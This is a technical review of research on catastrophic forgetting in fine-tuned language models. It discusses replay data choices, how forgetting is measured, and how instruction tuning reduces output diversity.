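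The comparison that isolates the effect of who wrote the replayed answers uses hard targets and the same prompts throughout. Forgetting averaged 7.5 points with the dataset's answers and 3.1 points with the model's own, which gave less forgetting in five of six settings. SmolLM3 accounts for part of the gap, since its MMLU accuracy fell by 18.2 and 12.3 points with the dataset's answers. Without SmolLM3, the averages are 5.8 and 2.4 points, so the effect doesn't depend on that model alone.

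Shi and colleagues looked for a formatting error that might explain SmolLM3's losses. About half of the dataset's academic answers began with an empty reasoning block, which the chat template had already supplied. After training on these answers, SmolLM3 assigned a probability of about 30% to starting its own answer with another empty block. When the researchers removed the blocks and trained it again, it stopped doing this, but its MMLU score stayed well below the original level and average forgetting rose to about 15 points in both settings. The dataset's answers may have differed from SmolLM3's own in quality, length or style, and the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the losses.

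Changing the context had the largest effect. Start-token replay and InstructReplay both use soft targets, text written by the model and the same number of response tokens, yet the model forgot 9.2 points with start-token replay and 2.4 with InstructReplay. The confidence interval for the difference in overall score excluded zero in four of the six settings. But the two methods differ in content as well as format. The general instructions cover mathematics, code and precise instruction following, which are close to what the five tests measure, while start-token samples cover whatever the model happens to write. Shi and colleagues did not replay the same text with and without the template, which would be necessary to isolate its effect.

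The template markers alone evidently provide little protection. When the replay loss covered the answers from the new training data, the model saw these markers in every example, yet IFEval accuracy fell by 43 points. Those answers were short and factual, and the replay loss covered only about a tenth as many tokens as in the other replay variants. Even so, start-token text with no markers protected instruction following much better. The advantage of InstructReplay therefore seems to come from long answers to many kinds of request, and such answers usually appear in the chat template.

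Whether it matters more for replay data to have the right format or the right author depends on the model. For Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini, the dataset's answers caused less forgetting than start-token samples, even though the model had written the samples itself. For SmolLM3, the start-token samples caused less forgetting. The difference in targets may also have affected these rankings, since the samples had soft targets and the dataset's answers had hard ones.

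### Why Verilog training gave a different picture

In the Verilog experiment of *Forgetting in Language Models*, start-token samples did much better. The samples, which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote, included the beginnings of a report on a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. Soft targets on these samples almost eliminated forgetting, as they did on OLMo 3's pretraining text.

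OLMo 3's text was harmful with hard targets but safe with soft targets, so the text alone can't have been the cause. The paper's tentative explanation is that Llama was learning another new distribution. This fits the difference between the two losses, because soft targets used OLMo 3's documents only to keep Llama's predictions the same.

Shi and colleagues tested the dataset's answers only with hard targets, but this explanation suggests testing them with soft targets too. If soft targets neutralise another author's style in chat as they did in raw text, the dataset's answers might work almost as well as the model's own. The result isn't certain, because the prefixes would still come from another author and might differ from those the model produces when it writes its own answers. Using soft targets and training on the model's own text are therefore partly substitutes. The target type hardly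 matters when the model wrote the text, but it can determine whether someone else's text helps or harms.

*Forgetting in Language Models* also reports a difference between hard and soft targets on self-generated text and attributes it to noisier gradients and small batches. Shi and colleagues found a much smaller difference on average. They used 32 replay sequences per update, which would reduce the noise and may explain the smaller difference, though their models and tasks were also different.

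A simpler explanation for the apparent conflict over start-token samples is that the Verilog experiment measured forgetting with only three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and ARC-Challenge (school science). In the factual fine-tuning experiments, MMLU scores barely changed even without replay, and the large losses were on tests that required written answers. Llama may therefore have lost some of its ability to follow detailed instructions in the Verilog experiment without any effect on its multiple-choice scores. The Verilog result is good evidence that start-token replay protects general knowledge, but not that it preserves an assistant's behaviour.

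The training recipes also differed. Shi and colleagues gave the replay loss a weight of 0.25 and used equal numbers of replay and new sequences. They report that the Verilog recipe was tried with weights of 1, 3 and 10. It used one replay sequence for every four new ones and made five passes through the data. Shi and colleagues' results therefore apply to start-token text under their own settings, and a higher weight might have made that text more protective.

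### Raw text and assistant answers

The InstructReplay experiments never replayed real documents, so they don't directly compare pretraining text with assistant answers. The closest substitute, start-token samples, recovered about two thirds of the IFEval loss despite containing no chat markers, which means that replaying text in one format does a good deal to protect behavior in the other. IFEval still ended 14 points below its original level with start-token samples, compared with less than 3 points below with InstructReplay.

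Part of that protection may come from what instruction-tuned models generate without a prompt. Bansal and Sanghavi sampled text from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Given only the start token, it often generated "Wait", a typical word in its reasoning, followed by self-questioning. Replaying such samples therefore also reinforces behavior the model learned in its latest training, which replaying ordinary web pages would not do.

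They then fine-tuned this model on medical reasoning and measured whether it kept its mathematical ability. Replaying start-token samples preserved that ability better than using LoRA, penalizing changes in the weights, or averaging the old and new weights after training. They did not compare the samples with the model's answers to a broad set of instructions, a comparison Shi and colleagues later made with other models.

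Bansal and Sanghavi also studied a base model, OLMo-1B, whose pretraining data are public. They tuned it on mathematical questions with worked answers and checked whether it kept its other abilities. Replaying text that the model had generated from its start token worked better than replaying real pretraining text. Both kinds of replay used raw text and hard targets, so the comparison is between text written by the model and text written by others. The likely reason for the result is that a model with 1 billion parameters predicts its training corpus imperfectly, so training on real documents keeps changing it to fit the corpus, whereas training on its own samples keeps it close to its original state.

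This result supports replaying raw text when a base model is first tuned, but it casts doubt on whether the original documents are the best replay data. It comes from one small model and one task. It concerns only the model's existing ability, so it doesn't conflict with Kotha and Liang's finding that pretraining text can improve performance on the new task.

In the same paper, Bansal and Sanghavi had the model answer the new training questions, then trained it on both its own answers and the supplied ones. This worked poorly because the model was being trained to give two different answers after exactly the same prefix. Developers who want to replay a model's own answers should therefore use prompts from outside the new task.

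### Making replay data when the originals are closed

Sampling from the start token needs no outside data. The developer gives a frozen copy of the model only this token, lets it generate text to a chosen length, and repeats the process many times. The developer has little control over what the samples contain, so a rare but valuable skill will seldom appear in them. InstructReplay gives the developer more control but requires a collection of prompts. The model generates the answers, so the prompts can come from any suitable public dataset.

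Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, make both the prompts and the answers with models. Their method has three steps:

1. The base model sees two examples of an earlier task and writes a new instruction and answer in the same style. The researchers use the base model because instruction tuning on specific tasks can weaken the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.
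2. The latest version of the model replaces the answer with its own, so that the replay data reflect what it has learned since.
3. A clustering program groups the new examples by similarity and keeps those near the centre of each group, which gives a varied set with fewer odd cases.

In their experiments, the examples in the first step came from 1% of the real task data, but a developer without such data could write similar examples by hand. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on five tasks in succession and scored how closely its answers on all five matched the reference answers. The model averaged 52.6 with this method, 50.5 when the researchers replayed a random 10% of the real old examples, and 32.3 without rehearsal. Synthetic examples with the model's own answers worked slightly better than real examples, which is consistent with the effect of authorship in the InstructReplay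 experiments. The number and choice of examples also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate authorship.

A developer can also try to recover the instructions from an earlier tuning stage. Fei Ding and Baiqiao Wang did this in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* by sampling user turns from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. *Forgetting in Language Models* warns that loss masking may leave a model unable to write user turns, because the model is never trained to predict them, but Llama 3 evidently could write them. The samples included many requests for code, mathematics and reasoning, but nobody outside Meta can check how closely they match the original tuning data because that data is closed.

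Ding and Wang then collected nine answers to each instruction, three each from Llama 3, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The same three models scored all nine, and the researchers kept the answer with the highest average score. In the final training mixture, 83% was this general data and 17% was a private set of medical questions and answers. They compared this mixture with others in which the 83% came from one of eight public instruction datasets.

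The original model averaged 39.0 on four general tests. It averaged 39.2 after training with the reconstructed data and between 35.9 and 38.8 with the public datasets. The largest differences were in difficult mathematics, where the model kept its original score of 23.3 with the reconstructed data but fell to 15.4 with GenQA, one of the public datasets. All of these mixtures contained instructions and assistant answers, so the right format was not enough to prevent forgetting. The range of tasks probably mattered too, although the datasets also differed in who wrote the answers and how good they were.

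Ding and Wang also tried simpler ways of answering the reconstructed instructions. A single unfiltered answer from Llama 3 itself gave an average of 38.8, and the best of three gave 39.1. The committee of models added only another 0.15 points, far too little to show that outside answers are better than the model's own, especially since some of the chosen answers may have come from Llama 3. The paper reports neither a run on medical data alone nor any medical scores, so it doesn't show how much forgetting the 83% of general data prevented or whether it interfered with the medical training.

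### Jupiter-N as a case of practice

Locai Labs built Jupiter-N by adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters. The lab wanted to add Welsh and knowledge of British culture, and to improve the model's use of the command line. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, about 22% of the training examples were replay, all in the assistant's format. The replay consisted of 15,000 examples from Nemotron's public instruction data, 8,200 of the model's own answers to chat and instruction prompts, and about 2,000 longer reasoning traces that the model had written.

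Nemotron can answer with or without written reasoning, depending on a setting in the chat template. The developer replayed both kinds of answer so that training on one would not weaken the other. The argument for assistant-format replay also applies within the template, because each setting puts the model in a different context. The developer used hard targets and computed the loss only on the assistant's tokens.

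Replay's share of the mixture again depends on the unit. By the report's token counts, it was only about 10%, because the command-line examples averaged roughly 20,000 tokens each. But the training program used sequences of 2,048 tokens. If it cut longer examples at that length, replay's share of the tokens was considerably higher.

Jupiter-N improved on the new tasks and kept the abilities that the developer tested. Its score on a command-line test rose from 43.6% to 52.7%. On GSM8K, the school-level mathematics test, it scored 94.0%, against 93.6% for the original model. With written reasoning switched on, IFEval accuracy stayed at 90.2%, and with reasoning off it rose from 79.9% to 81.0%. The developer did not train a version of the large model without replay, so we can't tell how much replay contributed to these results. The developer also used LoRA and a single pass through the data,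 both of which could have limited forgetting.

Experiments with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model give some indication of replay's effect. With reasoning on, training without replay lowered IFEval accuracy from 88.7% to 86.1%, while training with replay of the model's own answers gave 88.2%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. The replayed answers came from chat and instruction-following prompts, which may be why they helped only one of the two skills. However, the developer also changed other training settings between these runs. In separate runs with reasoning off, the model kept its GSM8K score but lost 3.7 points on IFEval despite the same kind of replay. After these tests, the developer added Nemotron's original instruction data to the mixture for the large model.

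## Whether replay keeps knowledge or only low loss on web text

Researchers who report that replay prevents forgetting may mean that loss on web text stays low, that benchmark averages hold up, or that the model can still recall particular facts. These measures can diverge. In Thede and colleagues' legal experiment, for example, a small share of replay prevented much more of the rise in loss than of the fall in task accuracy.

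### What each measure misses

Loss on pretraining text takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly, so Bethune and colleagues could fit a scaling law to it. But it averages over every token, and few tokens depend on a fact the model could forget. Suppose that one token in a thousand completes a rare fact, such as the year of a treaty, and that tuning cuts the model's probability for those tokens from 61% to 0.7%. The loss on each of them rises from 0.5 to 5, and the model has lost nearly all of these facts. Yet the average loss rises by only 0.0045, which is smaller than the typical error of the scaling law.

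Loss on web text can also rise when the model has forgotten nothing. Tuning on chat may shift the model's predictions toward shorter sentences and a different tone, which makes it worse at predicting web pages even if it can still answer every question it could before. Replaying web text would reverse that shift and lower the loss without preserving any additional knowledge.

Benchmark averages are closer to what users care about, but they depend on the wording of the prompt and on how the scoring program finds the answer in the model's output. They also let a gain on one question cancel a loss on another. Shi and colleagues' forgetting score doesn't let a gain on one test offset a loss on another, but gains and losses within the same test can still cancel.

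The most direct way to measure knowledge is to ask the model for particular facts before and after tuning. But this tests only the facts the researcher chose, and exact-match scoring marks a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently from the reference answer.

Replay may preserve low loss on web text better than it preserves rare facts, because a short tuning run replays only a tiny part of the pretraining corpus, and most rare facts don't appear in that part. Replay can preserve facts outside that part only indirectly, by limiting changes to weights the model uses for both those facts and the replayed text.

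### Counting the answers that change

A model could answer 70 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly both before and after tuning, even if ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. Its average accuracy would be unchanged, but the ten new correct answers wouldn't help someone who needed one of the ten that were lost.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* counts these changes question by question. Its measure of forgetting, F, is the share of answers that change from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share that change from wrong to right. Both are 10% in the example.

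Some of these changes are luck, because a model that guesses correctly once may guess wrongly the next time. The paper assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. In the example, 30 wrong answers imply about 40 guesses, of which 10 happened to be right, so the model really knew 60 answers. The paper multiplies the share of lucky answers before tuning by the error rate after tuning, and subtracts the result:

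F_true = F − (1 − a_pre) · (1 − a_post) / (k − 1), or zero if this is negative,

where a_pre and a_post are the accuracies before and after. Here the correction is 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3%, which leaves 7% forgetting. That is 7 of the 60 answers the model knew, or about 12%. The correction for backward transfer is identical. (The paper's own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70% with four options, gives about 6% after correction, but the formula yields 8%.)

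The correction is too small if the model knows the same things before and after. Suppose it knew the same 60 answers both times and guessed afresh on the other 40. Then 40 × 1/4 × 3/4, or 7.5, answers would turn wrong by chance, but the formula would remove only 3 of them. A model that tends to repeat its old guesses would produce fewer chance changes. As a check, the paper also counted only the changes that two runs agreed on, and the two measures correlated strongly across tests. The percentages are therefore more reliable for comparing models and subjects than as exact amounts of lost knowledge.

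The table gives the corrected results for instruction tuning, averaged over all subjects.

| Model | Known before tuning | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.6% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.3% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5% | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Llama's average score would rise by about 0.6 points, even though the model lost correct answers worth 10.8 points, or about a fifth of what it had known. If every test question had four options, the remaining effect of guessing could account for 4 or 5 of those points, so the true loss may be closer to a tenth of what it had known.

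Llama's losses were largest in the groups of tests labelled culture, where 25.3% of answers turned wrong and 3.9% turned right, and knowledge, where 20.6% turned wrong and 10.8% turned right. Guessing can't explain gaps that wide. But the labels are misleading, because the culture group consists of two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and reading comprehension as well as questions about facts. In science and technology, which relies mostly on MMLU's academic questions, 5.9% of Llama's answers turned wrong and 15.1% turned right.

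Some of those gains may come from how the paper tested the models. The tuned models reasoned step by step before answering, while the base models saw worked examples and, on MMLU, answered without reasoning. The comparison therefore measures what each kind of model can do with a suitable prompt, which isn't quite the same as what it knows.

### How much models lose without replay

The Qwen and Llama results come from finished models, and the paper does not report how much raw text, if any, their developers mixed into instruction tuning. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did their own training. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on long worked solutions to math problems, with no general data mixed in.

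| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six mathematics tests | 38.0 → 48.0 | 20.1 → 36.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 55.0 → 59.0 | 43.7 → 50.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.4 → 32.9 | 24.6 → 19.4 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 73.9 → 54.4 | 78.1 → 33.5 |
| Average of seven tests outside mathematics | 59.9 → 57.9 | 52.7 → 50.5 |

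The average score on tests outside mathematics fell by only about 2 points in each model, because gains on tests such as MMLU-Pro partly offset losses of 20 and 45 points on IFEval. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught models new facts. In both studies, an instruction-tuned model lost much more of its assistant behaviour than of its academic knowledge.

Other changes to training also reduced these losses, so the losses don't measure how much a model needs replay. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen at a quarter of the original learning rate, it scored 68.9 on IFEval instead of 54.4, and its scores on two mathematics competitions were only slightly lower. They also tried ignoring any training token whose probability had risen more than 28% above its value in a recent copy of the model. With this method, Qwen scored 73.0 on IFEval and Llama 69.8, and both came within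 about a point of ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics average. Checking the learning rate first would therefore help a developer judge whether the training data caused a large loss without replay.

Both of those models had already been through instruction tuning. Zhu and colleagues also tuned a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses. They describe the resulting drop in scores on general tests, including MMLU, as severe, but show its size only on a graph. For Qwen2.5-7B-VL-Instruct, a model that also accepts images, they report that MMLU accuracy fell from 63.1% to 45.4% after training on mathematical reasoning. Knowledge scores can therefore fall sharply without replay, even though MMLU-Pro rose in the two text-only instruction-tuned models.

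During pretraining, many code models learn infilling, a skill that has no counterpart in instruction data. The model writes the missing piece of a program from the code on both sides of the gap, and special markers in the pretraining text show where the gap is. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of two families of code models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. The tuned models were better at following instructions but generally worse at infilling, though the decline was smaller for Qwen than for DeepSeek. Among the infilling problems that only one of the two versions could solve, the base models solved more.

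Chang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a public set of coding instructions and tested it at intermediate points to see when the change happens. Instruction following improved while infilling generally declined, though neither did so steadily. In one failure they describe, a tuned model added unnecessary conditional branches that made the program crash. The model may still be able to write the missing lines but no longer stop after them. Replaying ordinary source code might keep the loss on code low without fixing this problem, because ordinary files contain no infilling markers. By the same reasoning that supports assistant-format replay, the replayed code should include marked gaps.

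A model can also do much worse on one test after tuning despite replay. Iyer and colleagues used raw text for 5% of the updates when they tuned OPT-IML. With 32 worked examples in the prompt, the 30-billion-parameter base model scored 78.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the tuned model scored 69.2%, even though average accuracy rose. PIQA has two options per question, so random guessing scores 50%. If every answer was either correct without guessing or a random guess, the share answered without guessing fell from 57.6% to 38.4%, a drop of a third.

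That comparison has no model tuned without raw text, so we can't tell whether the 5% prevented a larger loss on PIQA or had no effect. The drop also may not be a loss of physical knowledge, because tuning may have made the model worse at using 32 examples in a prompt.

### General text as protection for memorised facts

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Large Language Models*, directly tested whether unrelated text can protect particular facts. They trained a base model on 2,000 facts until it could recall all of them. They then trained it on either more facts or a skill, such as mathematics, programming or chat, and tested its recall of the original 2,000. One set of facts paired random eight-character codes, which the model couldn't have seen before. The other sets came from PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions, and included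 only questions that the model couldn't already answer.

Their method, REMIX, adds two parts of unrelated data to each part of training data. The unrelated data are either sequences of random English words or general text from Knowledge Pile, a collection of documents from public corpora. Chen and colleagues checked that neither contained the facts. The table shows the percentage of facts that Llama-3-8B still recalled after the second stage, averaged over that stage's datasets.

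| Data mixed in | Codes, after more facts | Codes, after a skill | TriviaQA, after more facts | TriviaQA, after a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 57.9 |
| Random words in stage 1 | 28.8 | 77.9 | 51.0 | 68.3 |
| General text in stage 1 | 8.4 | 52.2 | 8.8 | 77.8 |
| Random words in stage 2 | 2.1 | 28.8 | 22.3 | 60.6 |
| General text in stage 2 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 90.6 | 56.3 |
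| Random words in stage 1, general text in stage 2 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 88.9 | 62.0 |

Including general text in the second stage, which is the closest to replay during tuning, had very uneven effects. When the second stage taught more facts, the general text raised recall of the TriviaQA facts from 39.8% to 90.6%. When that stage taught a skill, the general text raised recall of the PopQA facts from 58.4% to 72.2%, but it did not change recall of the TriviaQA facts and it lowered recall of the codes.

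The results for UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, are the most relevant to instruction tuning. After training on it alone, the model recalled 66.6% of the codes, 48.5% of the PopQA facts and 67.6% of the TriviaQA facts. With general text added during the chat training, it recalled 70.2%, 74.7% and 69.8%. Adding the text earlier, while the model was learning the facts, gave 74.3%, 90.9% and 90.1%. A developer who wants certain facts to survive instruction tuning may therefore gain more from changing how the model learns them than from replay afterwards.

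Chen and colleagues also tried simple replay, mixing some of the original facts into the second stage. With 10% of the facts replayed, the model recalled 41.6% of the codes after learning more facts, compared with 53.2% for the best version of REMIX. Their claim that REMIX often outperforms replay is based on cases like this. When the second stage taught a skill, replaying 10% of the facts raised recall from 40.1% to 83.9%, higher than any of REMIX's averages for those tasks. Simple replay looks like the better choice when the original facts are available and the next stage is ordinary instruction tuning.

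REMIX also helped less in Mistral-7B, which forgot less to begin with. It raised recall of the codes from 15.0% to 43.5% after training on more facts and from 16.8% to 57.0% after training on a skill. But it lowered recall of the PopQA facts from 96.8% to 91.7% after training on a skill, so mixing in unrelated data can lower recall when there is little forgetting to prevent.

Chen and colleagues use gradients to explain why unrelated text can protect a fact. A training step on new data raises the loss on the old facts when the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions. Mixing data into the second stage changes the direction of the step and may reduce this conflict. Mixing data into the first stage changes the weights from which the second stage starts, so later steps may interfere less.

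They looked for signs of this inside Llama with the logit lens, which reads a next-token prediction from each intermediate layer. In a run where REMIX worked, the correct answer appeared among the ten most likely tokens in earlier layers, and in more layers, than it did without mixing. They infer that the model had stored the facts in more places, which made them harder to overwrite. The evidence comes from comparing a few runs and doesn't establish that the wider storage caused the better recall. It fits the finding that random words can help, since random words contain no information about the facts.

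The closest later test is Feng and colleagues' experiment with replay during post-training. Replay protected a new skill in small models but had little effect in larger ones. Feng and colleagues measured loss, and they used far less unrelated text than Chen and colleagues, whose mixtures were two thirds unrelated text. Feng's result therefore neither confirms nor refutes REMIX.

REMIX's facts also differ from most pretrained knowledge because the model learned each one in a short burst, whereas a pretraining corpus repeats well-known facts in many different wordings. That repetition may make well-known facts harder to forget, while rare facts, which appear only a few times, may be easier to forget. The experiment shows that general text can protect facts it doesn't contain, but the effect may differ in size for pretrained knowledge.

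### Lost knowledge and inaccessible knowledge

When a tuned model gives a wrong answer, the clearest test of whether it still stores the fact is to change the prompt without changing the weights. If the model then answers correctly, it had not lost the fact.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* tested models that had continued pretraining on code or mathematics. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when they were asked questions in a chat template with no examples, but much of the forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. When asked who was president of the United States, a code model might reply and then continue with program code. The answer was often somewhere in this output, but the scoring program would mark the fact as lost.

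The same problem affects comparisons between training sets. Two groups of developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason. The version trained only on code lost 17.7% of its answers and gained 6.7%, while OpenThinker3, trained on a broader mixture, lost 8.4% and gained 9.7%. The paper recommends mixing in general-domain data based on such comparisons. But the code model sometimes gave a number when the question asked for a letter, so some of its extra loss came from the format of its answers. The recipes also differed in other ways, and nobody varied the general data alone.

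Worked examples also closed the gap between InstructGPT's purely supervised model and GPT-3 on DROP. The *Mapping* paper cites a 2024 study in which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes which task a model infers from the prompt and does not erase its abilities.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, simple replay of 10% of the facts raised recall from 40.1% to 83.9%. If replay had helped only those facts, recall could have reached at most about 46%, so it must have helped with others too. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had kept associations it could no longer retrieve. That is plausible, but they replayed the facts throughout the second stage, so replay may have prevented the loss instead of reversing it.

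A stricter test would run the second stage without replay, retrain the model on some of the facts it now gets wrong, and then check whether it also gets the others right. If it does, the weights must have kept those facts. Hetherington and Seidenberg's relearning experiment was an early test of this kind, though it tested only the retrained items.

Some forgetting must be a real loss of knowledge rather than a failure to retrieve it, especially in a model near its capacity limit. Changing the prompt cannot recover knowledge that the new training has overwritten.

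The distinction affects what a developer should replay. If worked examples restore the answers, the model has kept the knowledge, and a modest amount of replay in the format people will use may make it accessible again. If they don't, the developer may need to replay text containing the missing facts or teach them again, and can't identify those facts from low loss on a sample of web pages.

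## Whether replay keeps outputs varied

There is little direct evidence that replay keeps outputs varied, even though it reduces forgetting. A tuned model may still be able to produce several good answers to a question but give nearly everyone the same one. Many studies have measured how instruction tuning narrows outputs, but only one experiment appears to have mixed raw text into instruction tuning and then measured the variety of the answers, and the gains were small.

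### Measuring variety

Diversity within a prompt is the variation among repeated answers to the same prompt, and output narrowing reduces it. Diversity across prompts is the range a model covers over a whole set of prompts. A model has some diversity across prompts but none within them if it always writes about a lighthouse keeper when asked for a sea story and about a retired detective when asked for a crime story.

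Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ p_i · log₂ p_i, summed over the answers.

If a pretrained model gives eight answers with equal probability, each p_i is 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits. Suppose that after tuning, one answer has a probability of 0.93 and the other seven have 0.01 each. The entropy is then 0.93 × 0.105 + 7 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.56 bits. Ten samples would contain about 5.9 different answers on average before tuning and 1.7 afterwards.

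Token entropy applies this formula to the model's probabilities for the next token. It is easy to compute, but it counts differences in wording as well as differences in content. "The Loire" and "It's the Loire" begin with different tokens, so a model with high token entropy may be giving the same answer in different words.

Other measures compare finished answers. Self-BLEU measures how many words and short phrases each answer shares with the other answers to the same prompt, so a high score means little variety. Researchers sometimes report 1−Self-BLEU so that a higher score means more variety. Unique-2 is the share of word pairs that are distinct. Researchers can get closer to meaning by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and averaging the distances between the embeddings. The NoveltyBench benchmark uses a trained classifier to identify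 answers that differ in substance and counts them, so ten rewordings of the same joke should count as one.

### How far instruction tuning narrows outputs

*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five open models on 53 story ideas from an internet forum. Each model wrote 50 stories per idea. The tuned versions wrote less varied stories on every measure, within and across prompts, though their stories looked more like human ones. Each prompt included the first 20 tokens of a different human story, because the base models otherwise often wrote something that wasn't a story. These openings add some variety, so the experiment may understate how much tuning reduces it.

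For two of the models, OLMo and OLMo 2, the developers had released checkpoints from each stage of tuning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, reduced it further. DPO reduced diversity across prompts much more than supervised tuning did. A final stage of reinforcement learning had little effect. Replay during instruction tuning can do little about narrowing in these later stages.

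In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found a different pattern in Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The Think version was trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's supervised checkpoint and was trained on 2.2 million examples from more varied sources.

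| Share of the base model's diversity that remained | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

A third version went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and kept 93%. Which stage reduces variety most therefore seems to depend on the training data as well as the method. Further tuning on broader data can also restore some variety, as in the rise from 38% to 62%, although Karouzos and colleagues caution that part of the recovery may come simply from retraining a narrowed model.

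Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so not all of the drop is harmful. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval, but only 38% on the programming problems in MBPP. The result also depends on how variety is measured. On creative writing, the Think model's stories became much more similar by embedding distance, which fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but their wording became more varied by another measure, which rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

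In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) found a similar conflict between measures. They compared base and tuned versions of three models on three multiple-choice tests, and had each model write five explanations for its chosen answer. After tuning, 1−Self-BLEU fell in all nine comparisons. The smallest drop was about 0.04, and the largest was from 0.813 to 0.626, for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. Unique-2 fell in six comparisons and rose in three.

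Tuned models may choose different answers or write explanations of a different length, and either could affect these scores. On one of the tests, CommonsenseQA, Proskurina and colleagues therefore kept only the questions on which both versions chose the same answer, and matched explanation lengths. 1−Self-BLEU still fell for every model, by 0.012 to 0.069, but by less than without these controls. For Llama, the drop shrank from 0.041 to 0.012.

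Finished instruct models have often had preference training too, so comparing them with base models doesn't isolate instruction tuning. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tuned six models themselves with one pass through Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 instructions and responses. In the three models that had previously only been pretrained, tuning raised average Self-BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 11.0 to 23.6 for story endings and from 11.7 to 41.8 for answers to short prompts. Supervised tuning alone can therefore narrow outputs substantially. It also improved the answers, with another model's rating on the short prompts rising from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5.

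### Why tuning narrows outputs

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes for the loss of variety in outputs after tuning. One is that the model neglects rare patterns in the tuning set. If most of the jokes in the set are about animals and a few are about the weather, the model may learn only the animal jokes. The other is that the model forgets the base distribution, the range of answers it would have given before tuning. It then stops telling jokes it learned in pretraining that don't appear in the tuning set.

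Replay directly addresses only forgetting. Pretraining text contains none of the rare tuning examples, so replaying it can't give them more weight. It might indirectly help keep outputs varied by limiting overfitting, as Kotha and Liang's results suggest, but a model can overfit less and still favour the most common kind of answer.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that narrow tuning data also makes outputs less varied. Even a model that reproduces the full range of a narrow dataset will give narrow answers. To test this, they tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories that differed in their range of topics. One set had 5 equally common topics, another 14 and another 48 (entropies of 2.3, 3.8 and 5.6 bits). The topics of the model's own stories were more varied when those in the training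 set were.

Springer and colleagues also found that tuning on more examples reduced diversity, and that models with a lower loss on unseen tuning data wrote less varied stories. Kotha and Liang found that replay lowers the loss on unseen instruction data, so replay could make outputs less varied if the same correlation held when the replay share changed. But Springer and colleagues varied the training settings and the amount of data, not the replay share, so the correlation may not apply to replay.

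### From less forgetting to more variety

A model's probabilities depend on the context, so a model that keeps its pretraining distribution won't necessarily use it when it answers a user. The argument that replay remedies the narrowing of outputs assumes that it will.

If the eight equally likely answers from the earlier example also appear equally often in web documents, the tuned model may still give each a probability of 1/8 after a document's opening words, for an entropy of 3 bits. Under the chat template, the same model may give one answer a probability of 0.93 and each of the others 0.01. If the replay data are raw text, the replay loss on these answers is already as low as it can be, so it does not make the chat probabilities more equal. In this case, replay would have prevented forgetting on documents, but the chat answers would still have become less varied.

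An experiment by Springer and colleagues shows how large such a gap can be. They pretrained models on text with short tags describing each passage's topic, setting and other features. During instruction tuning, the models saw matching tags before each response, but the loss excluded the tags, so the models weren't trained to predict the narrow range of topics in the tuning data. When such a model answers a prompt, it first writes its own tags and then a response that fits them.

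Across many stories from models with 2.5 billion parameters, the entropy of features such as genre, location and the main character's name was 8.56 after ordinary pretraining and 6.88 after ordinary tuning. The tagged model scored 8.30 when it wrote tags first, but 7.01 when it answered directly. This method isn't replay, but it shows that a model can produce a wide range of topics in one context and lose most of that range in another.

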